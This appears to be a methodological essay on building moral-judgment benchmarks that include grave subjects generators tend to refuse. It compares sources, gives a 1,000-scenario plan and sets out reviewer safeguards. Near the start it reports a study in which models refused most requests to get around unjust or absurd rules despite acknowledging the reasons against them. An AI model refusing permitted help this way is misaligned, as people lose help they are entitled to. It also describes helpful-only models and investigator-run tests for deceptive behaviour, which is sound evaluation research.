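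*Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) provides evidence that models can recognize reasons against a rule and still refuse to help someone get around it. The study asked 18 model configurations for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even when helping posed no separate safety risk. In 57.5% of cases the response engaged with the reasons against the rule, but the models mostly declined anyway. Another language model classified the responses, and people can disagree about when a rule deserves to be broken. Even so, the refusals are poor evidence of what the models could say about the rules.

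*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) looked for the same separation inside models and identified one pattern of internal activity for the decision to refuse and another for a moral verdict. The two were clearly distinct in OLMo and Llama models, and distinct by a smaller margin in Qwen. This makes it less plausible that a refusal is simply a verdict of "wrong", though, as the paper points out, it doesn't prove that refusal ignores moral content altogether.

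Safety failures can also be moral failures, as when a model helps somebody plan an assault. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* shows how often refusals come with moral reasons. But those reasons concern whether the model should help, and a model can give them without judging who is to blame, how much, or what a person in the situation should do next.

### How much do the hard cases matter?

People who want hard cases in benchmarks argue that mistakes on them can have serious consequences. Lee and colleagues warn that a definite answer to a truly ambivalent dilemma can mislead people and, where the stakes are high, cause irreversible damage. For example, bad advice to a teenager whose stepfather is abusing her may leave her in the house with him, while bad advice about a wedding invitation would at worst end a friendship.

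The opposing argument is that people mostly bring ordinary problems to chatbots, so a benchmark should focus on those, where a small improvement helps many people, and leave dangerous conversations to safety testing. On this view, a dataset such as DailyDilemmas has roughly the right contents.

The disagreement depends on how common grave cases are, how much harm errors on them do, and how often the model makes those errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of requests for moral advice concern grave cases, that an error on one does 100 times as much harm as an error on an everyday case, and that the model errs equally often on both. The grave cases then account for about half of the total harm. If the model errs twice as often on them, they account for about two thirds. But if only one request in 100,000 is grave, their share is about 0.1% at equal error rates, and the everyday cases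 deserve nearly all the attention.

The argument depends on how often people bring these subjects to chatbots. Measuring that would require real conversations, sorted by subject and severity, and the companies that run chatbots hold the logs. Forum posts are a poor substitute, since forums ban some of these subjects and people may tell a chatbot what they would never post. Even the logs would understate the need for advice about a subject such as abuse if the model refused to discuss it, because users would stop raising it.

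Everyday moral dilemmas can also be serious. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a collection of dilemmas that ranges from disputes over queues and seats to child welfare and whether to report a crime. A language model rated the severity of 135 of them from 1 to 7, and the median was 4. Nearly half affected somebody vulnerable, most often a child. The most severe cases involved families and children, while none of those affecting strangers was rated above 5. The collection isn't a sample of chatbot conversations.

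Grave cases aren't rare in some uses. Wasson and colleagues point to models that support decisions in criminal justice, medicine and national security. A hospital or court would learn little from a benchmark of quarrels between roommates, even if it represents the public's questions well.

Advice can also affect people other than the person who acts on it. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) studied people who used models with a built-in moral stance. A model that favored moral rules made its users more inclined toward rule-based judgment, and this shift was associated with lower support for legalizing euthanasia and assisted dying. The estimate was modest (−0.22, interval −0.49 to −0.01), and the interval only just excluded zero. A model that favored the greater good had no clear effect on that support through a corresponding shift in judgment. If the finding holds up,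 a model's stance on assisted dying matters even when few of its users face that decision, because users may vote on whether to legalize it.

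## Choosing a source for the missing cases

When a model refuses to write a scenario about marital rape, the builder can have people write one, look for one in court judgments or novels, or try a different model. Most of these options cost more than asking the same model again, and each brings its own bias. The table gives rough ratings.

| Source | Sensitive subjects it covers | Cost | Realism | Legal and privacy risk | Bias it adds |
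|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars writing items | Any | High | Depends on the writer | Low | The writers' convictions |
| Psychology vignettes | Harmless taboos well, politics and grave violence poorly | Very low | Limited, often one sentence | Low | Familiar acts that fit one moral category |
| Advice columns and forums | Family conflict, some sex and crime | Low | High, but nobody can check the stories | Medium to high | House rules and the kind of person who posts |
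| Court and human rights records | Violence, sexual crime, repression | Medium | Very high | High, because the victims are real | Cases that reached a court or a campaigner |
| Literature | Violence, crime, adultery, punishment | Low to medium | Fictional but detailed | Low for old books | The period's views, and plots that models know |
| A more permissive generator | Varies by model | Very low | Like other generated text | Low | Its own style and gaps |
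| A developer's internal model | Probably wide | Unavailable to most | Like other generated text | Low for the developer | Results that outsiders can't reproduce |

### Scholars and psychologists

Scholars can write scenarios about anything, but they often write only a few. In *Conscience conflict?*, Hota and Jokinen test five open models on six human-written dilemmas about topics such as corruption and whistleblowing. They put each dilemma to each model ten times, collecting 300 answers. This repetition is useful for checking consistency, but it doesn't show how the models would respond to other dilemmas.

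Larger sets are possible. Two people with backgrounds in human rights, political science and ethics wrote all 1,124 questions in *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), a test based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They covered all 30 articles and took three themes for each from an existing framework, which limited their freedom to write only about what interested them. One question is whether to respect a death-row prisoner's consent to medical experiments. Another is whether the police may detain somebody who has made credible death threats but hasn't hurt anyone. Both are grave, but neither needs graphic language. Three of the four models answered all but one of their questions. Fanar, a Qatari model, gave no usable answer to 140, many of which its provider's filter had blocked.

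The labels are the weakness, because the same two people also judged the answers. They marked models as misaligned for agreeing that police should patrol some neighborhoods more heavily because of crime statistics. Their reason was that heavy policing produces more arrests, which then seem to justify it. Many people would dispute that verdict. A builder can reduce this bias by keeping the questions and having other people judge the answers.

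Human authors also leave things out. *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions about many cultures, dropped any question that somebody could see as disrespectful toward a cultural or ethnic group. The same rule in a moral dataset would probably remove the scenarios about desecrated flags and altars. A builder who hires writers should therefore tell them which subjects to cover and record any they decline.

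Psychologists have already written usable scenarios about harmless taboos. One of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, reproduced in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, describes a morgue employee who eats a pizza off a dead body. It is 16 words long and contains nothing gory. The vignettes also keep sentence structure and complexity similar across items, as *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* notes, so a difference between two ratings is less likely to come from the wording.

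Psychologists who adapt the vignettes may move them further from grave cases. The study *'It's not just immoral!'* used 61 behaviors, many adapted from the vignettes, and favored acts that people would know from experience or observation. This makes sense in an experiment with ordinary participants, but few of them have seen torture or an execution. The vignettes have also been public since 2015, so a model may have read them along with people's ratings. They work better as patterns for new items than as the items themselves.

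### Columns, records and novels

Clausen and colleagues name two datasets, Social-Chem-101 and Value Portrait, that supplement Reddit posts with letters to *Dear Abby*, an American advice column. Letters to a newspaper also come from people who don't use Reddit, but editors choose which ones to print and may well leave out the most disturbing.

Using more forums improves coverage. In *Moral Compass*, Aijaz, Batra and colleagues collected 13,576 cases from 28 Reddit forums, including some on legal and professional questions. They acknowledge that they can't verify the stories and that some may be invented. An invented story can still pose a good moral question, so this matters less for a benchmark than for research on people's lives.

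A language model then condensed each case to under 50 words, partly to remove explicit language. In a case about sexual coercion, the explicit words may state facts that the reader needs. Eight ethicists compared summaries with the originals, but only for 32 cases, which is too few to show how condensing affected rare subjects. The dataset includes the raw cases, so readers can make the comparison themselves. But publishing raw posts also lets anyone search for a sentence and find the person who wrote it.

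Court judgments contain the grave cases that forums ban, in sober language and with the facts that bear on blame. In 1884, for example, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy, whom they and a companion then ate to stay alive. The case combines killing, taboo and necessity, and can be summarized fairly in three sentences. But it is so famous that any large model can reproduce the verdict from its training data, so a dataset builder should look for obscure judgments and change the details. Clausen and colleagues describe datasets built from newspapers, television programs, games and film scripts, but none from court judgments.

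Court judgments have other problems. They name victims, and removing the names may not hide their identities if the crime was in the news. They leave out wrongs that victims never reported or that the law permits. The verdicts are legal, so people still have to judge the moral question.

Human rights reports cover abuses that no court has heard. Yu, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias*, built the dataset MSQAD from Human Rights Watch articles on 17 topics. GPT-4 derived keywords from each article's title and subtitles, then wrote about 28,000 questions in total, including 1,038 on torture and 2,940 on women's rights.

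These counts show that a source about grave subjects can bring those subjects into a generated dataset, but the printed questions show that individual acts and choices can be lost. One question is about how Malaysia should address allegations that refugees were tortured. Another is about how Mozambique can keep pregnant students in school while balancing several obligations. Both concern government policy, and neither describes a particular person's act against someone else or a choice that an individual has to make. GPT-4 may have softened the material, but it did not receive the body of the articles, where the details of the abuse would be. Human raters checked whether the questions fitted the articles for three topics, and torture wasn't one of them.

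A builder can keep more of the facts by starting from a structured record. *A New Task and Dataset on Detecting Attacks on Human Rights Defenders* (2023) provides 500 news articles in which people marked 13 attributes, including the victim, the type of perpetrator, the violation, the place and the time. The dataset is meant for training software to extract such details, but a writer could take the perpetrator and the violation from a record, invent the rest, then check that the finished scenario still includes the violation.

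Reports and news articles are usually copyrighted. *MOKA* (2023) collected news articles for a study of moral events, checked the publishers' terms of use, and concluded that American fair-use law covered the collection. That was the paper's own reading of the law, and a builder in another country may need to rely on different law. Having people write new scenarios from the facts, rather than copying the text, lowers the copyright risk.

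Old novels avoid most of these legal problems. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took dilemmas from four nineteenth-century books, including *Les Misérables*. A language model, Gemma-4 31B, picked out each dilemma and expressed it as a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A logic program then checked three things:

- P and D₁ can both hold.
- P and D₂ can both hold.
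- P, D₁ and D₂ can't all hold together.

To pass, a case must be a true conflict, in which the character can fulfill either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The program checked only the model's logical summary, so a dilemma would still pass if the model had turned a murder into a theft. The check also excludes cruelty that no duty supports, and many benchmarks need such cases. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues add that the books reflect their period's views on class, gender and religion.

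One study trained a small model on literary dilemmas and a copy on synthetic ones. The copy learned much the same way of arguing, but it was 4.6 percentage points more likely to side with whoever told the story. Each version was trained only once, so this is weak evidence that literary cases are better. The stronger reason to use novels is coverage, since they include adultery, execution and revenge without being limited by a model's refusals.

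### Another model as the writer

The easiest repair by far is to switch to a model that will write the missing cases when plainly asked, rather than press one that has declined. No model is permissive about everything, so a builder should run a small trial for each subject instead of trusting a model's general reputation.

The most permissive writer would be a model that never went through refusal training. Developers keep such models for internal use and call them "helpful-only" because their training makes them useful but doesn't teach them to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 test sessions run by "investigator" models, which were Claude Mythos 5 and a helpful-only variant of it. In each session, an investigator received a short description of a situation and improvised the rest. It wrote the user's messages and the standing instructions,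 and invented the tool results. Another model later scored the behavior of the model under test.

People wrote most of the roughly 2,100 descriptions by hand. So even a company with free access to an unrestricted model relied on people to decide what to test, and used the model to fill in the details. These sessions test conduct, such as whether a model deceives its user, rather than judgments about scenarios. The account shows that the method is practical, but Anthropic doesn't report how much grave material the helpful-only variant wrote that the ordinary model would have refused.

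Outside researchers can use the same approach, but they usually can't get the model. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for tests of this kind that works with any language model. The public collection of situations is smaller than the internal one. When Anthropic used Petri to compare its own models with those of other companies, it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as the investigators. Both are ordinary released models with refusal training, so an outsider who runs Petri the same way can expect the investigator to avoid some subjects.

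Researchers can also download the base versions of some open models, which have not had refusal training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares the refusal rates of one of them, Olmo 3 7B, and two further-trained models from the same family. Such a base model is free to study, but it follows instructions poorly, so researchers would have to discard or rewrite much of its output. They could instead ask a developer to run their requests on a helpful-only model and return the texts. Nobody else could then repeat the work, and the developer would have supplied part of a test of its own products.

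### Why both writers need a shared block

If a second generator receives only what the first one refused, as when the Chinese researchers gave Ernie the words ChatGPT had refused, subject and writing style vary together. A lower score on the second generator's scenarios may then come from longer sentences, odd phrasing or less obvious clues to the expected answer rather than from the serious subjects.

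Generators do differ in such ways. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models each write about a third of more than 410,000 user requests that pit two values against each other. They found that the models had distinct styles and tended to return to different topics. They welcomed these differences because they wanted variety, but the same differences are a nuisance in a dataset that compares subjects.

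A shared block, a set of requests that both generators write, helps separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the writing. Suppose Generator A writes the everyday scenarios, Generator B writes the sexual violence scenarios that A refused, and the model being tested gets 90% right on A's items and 70% on B's. Both generators then write the same 100 everyday requests, and the model gets 90% right on A's versions and 82% on B's. The subject is the same in both versions, so the 8-point difference comes from the writing. That leaves about 12 points of the original 20-point gap to attribute to the subject.

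A hundred requests is barely enough. If the model gets A's version right and B's wrong on 14 of them, and the reverse on six, the difference is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 17. With 400 shared requests and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 4 to 12.

The calculation also assumes that B's style has the same effect on a scenario about rape as on one about a borrowed car. To test this, the builder should make sure the shared block includes the most serious requests that both generators will fulfill. For subjects that A always refuses, people can write scenarios for some of the requests given to B, and the builder can compare their versions with B's.

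For Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself each worked through all 1,150 descriptions in the test. The published scores average the two sets of results, so readers can't see whether the choice of investigator mattered. A dataset builder who uses the same design should publish each investigator's scores separately.

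A builder who passes all the scenarios through one model to make the style uniform may lose the difficult cases they collected, because the model may soften the grave ones as it rewrites them.

### What hand-written examples can and cannot do

Seed examples help most when a generator will write about a subject but hasn't been shown what the builder wants. A model given five scenarios in which somebody dies and the text plainly says so is more likely to mention the death in the sixth. Examples can also set the length, where the story stops and how much context it includes. Because models copy examples closely, as the practitioner with the taco prompts discovered, a builder needs many of them and should rotate them.

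A generator may still refuse a request that comes with clear examples. Zhang and colleagues started from 150,000 random pairs of values and wrote three versions for each, for a possible 450,000 requests. Many attempts on sensitive topics ended in refusals, and about 410,000 requests remained after they removed refusals and incomplete outputs. The loss is under 9% overall, but it probably fell mostly on a few subjects. When a generator refuses despite clear examples, the builder should log the refusal and use another source.

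Examples also can't supply subjects that nobody thought of. Anthropic broadened Petri's test coverage by writing 70 descriptions of new situations for the public collection, including conflicts between professional duty and ethics.

### The case for leaving material out

Some material should stay out even if a source for it exists. Reviewers have to read every scenario, often several times, and some may have lived through the kind of abuse they are reading about. Concern for annotators was one reason nobody outside the team checked DailyDilemmas.

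How reviewers are recruited affects whether they feel free to stop. The annotators for *MOKA* were college students who earned $15 an hour, met the researchers weekly and received lenient grades. That was considerate treatment for work on news articles, but a student reviewing scenarios about rape might hesitate to skip items if the researcher also grades her. Builders should therefore not recruit people they grade to review grave material.

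Misuse is the other main worry. Most moral scenarios wouldn't help a wrongdoer. Knowing that a nurse stole a drug, for example, doesn't help anyone steal it. A few scenarios could help, such as those containing a working fraud script, a lethal dose, or a step-by-step account of how a man won a child's trust. The moral judgment almost never depends on these details, so the writer can leave them out. Answers can also be risky. MSQAD includes deliberately unacceptable responses, such as the claim that schools should expel pregnant students, and Yu and colleagues advise care because others could train models on the data.

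Graphic description is the easiest thing to give up. The following pair describes the same event.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Softened | A husband ignores his wife's wishes one night. His brother finds out and wonders whether to say something. |
| Plain | A woman tells her husband that she doesn't want sex. That night he has sex with her while she is unconscious from sleeping pills. He tells his brother, who has to decide whether to tell her. |

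The plain version states the act, her refusal, her inability to consent and the brother's choice. That is enough for a reader to call it rape, without any description of bodies. More detail would make the text more upsetting without changing who did what to whom. The softened version is so vague that a reader could think the husband only stayed out late.

Researchers can also study vividness itself, for instance by testing whether gruesome wording makes a model judge more harshly. That calls for a small, separate experiment with volunteers who know what they will read. No version should include sexual depictions of children. A benchmark can cover child abuse through scenarios about a teacher, relative or doctor who learns of it and has to act.

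These arguments justify limiting wording much more often than dropping a subject. A builder may have a good reason to drop one, such as having no reviewer willing to read about it, but the score then won't cover that subject.

### A plan for 1,000 scenarios

Suppose a builder wants to know whether a model judges everyday conflicts and the subjects that generators avoid equally well. The plan below has 400 everyday scenarios and 120 on each sensitive subject. These figures are choices rather than findings, and a different purpose would need different ones.

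| Subject | Mild | Moderate | Serious | Grave | Total | Material for human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conflicts | 160 | 140 | 80 | 20 | 400 | Themes from advice columns and forums |
| Sexual ethics | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 120 | Scholars' own cases, court judgments |
| Serious violence and suicide | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 | Court judgments, human rights reports |
| Harmless taboos | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 | Patterns from psychology vignettes |
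| Illegal acts | 30 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 120 | Court judgments, novels |
| Political cases | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 120 | Human rights reports, novels |
| Total | 260 | 290 | 260 | 190 | 1,000 | |

For harmless taboos, the level reflects how wrong people find the act, since nobody gets hurt. With 120 items per subject, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is precise enough to detect a serious weakness but not to rank similar models. Individual cells have too few items to score separately.

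A builder whose target set is 70% everyday conflicts can also use the same dataset by weighting each everyday item by 1.75 and each of the remaining items by 0.5. This gives the 70:30 ratio without discarding any scenarios.

The plan needs only one generator and one team of people to write the scenarios. The team turns the judgments, reports and novels into new scenarios of the same length and format, so that the dataset doesn't have a different style for every source. Before the generator starts, the builder randomly picks a fifth of the requests in each subject for the team to write. The generator then attempts all 1,000 requests in plain wording. The team also writes every scenario that the generator refuses, softens or replaces with something safer, which the builder identifies from the log and severity ratings described earlier.

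If the generator delivers 95% of the everyday scenarios and half of the others, it fails on 320 requests. The team writes scenarios for these and for the 200 requests in the random fifth. About 64 requests fall in both groups, so the team writes about 456 scenarios, which takes roughly 230 hours at half an hour each. The other 136 requests in the random fifth have both a human and a generated version, and these pairs form the shared block. The human versions go into the dataset and the generated ones into a companion file. A block of 136 will reveal only a large effect of writing style, so a builder with money left should enlarge it before adding new subjects.

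Five people review each scenario and rate its severity, so the 450 serious and grave ones require 2,250 readings. If each person reads at most 20 of these a day, that is about 113 days of work in total, or four to five days each for 25 raters. The daily limit is a cautious guess, and raters should be able to lower it.

Before they agree to take part, raters see a list of the subjects and a sample of the plainest wording. They can decline a whole subject or skip a single item without giving a reason or losing pay. The builder mixes serious items with mild ones, provides a contact for support, and reads everything first so that no rater sees a graphic passage that doesn't belong. At least two people label each scenario, none of whom wrote it.

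The builder can release most scenarios in a public file and keep a restricted file for those that closely follow a real victim's case or repeat hateful language that the judgment depends on. Researchers get access to the restricted file after agreeing not to republish the items or train models on them. The public file lists each restricted scenario's subject, severity and type of writer, so readers can see what the full set contains. The builder could also keep a random 100 items private and check later whether models do suspiciously better on the public ones.

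*Reporting.* The paper gives a row of counts for every subject. With invented numbers, the row for sexual ethics might read as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Generator wrote the scenario as requested | 60 |
| Generator refused | 27 |
| Content filter blocked the output | 4 |
| Generator softened the scenario | 22 |
| Generator substituted a safer subject | 7 |
| Total | 120 |

A note also records that people wrote 72 of the final 120 scenarios, and that the generator had also written 12 of those 72 as requested. It lists how many scenarios reviewers removed, why they removed each one, and whether it was replaced with one of the same severity.

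The last item is a list of what the dataset doesn't test. The list of blind spots in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 is a useful precedent. It mentions, for instance, that most of the sessions were in English. A list for this dataset might read: "We removed all nine scenarios about teenage suicide because two reviewers found them distressing, and we did not replace them. No scenario concerns genocide. All political cases take place in invented countries, so the scores do not show how a model judges the conduct of a real government."
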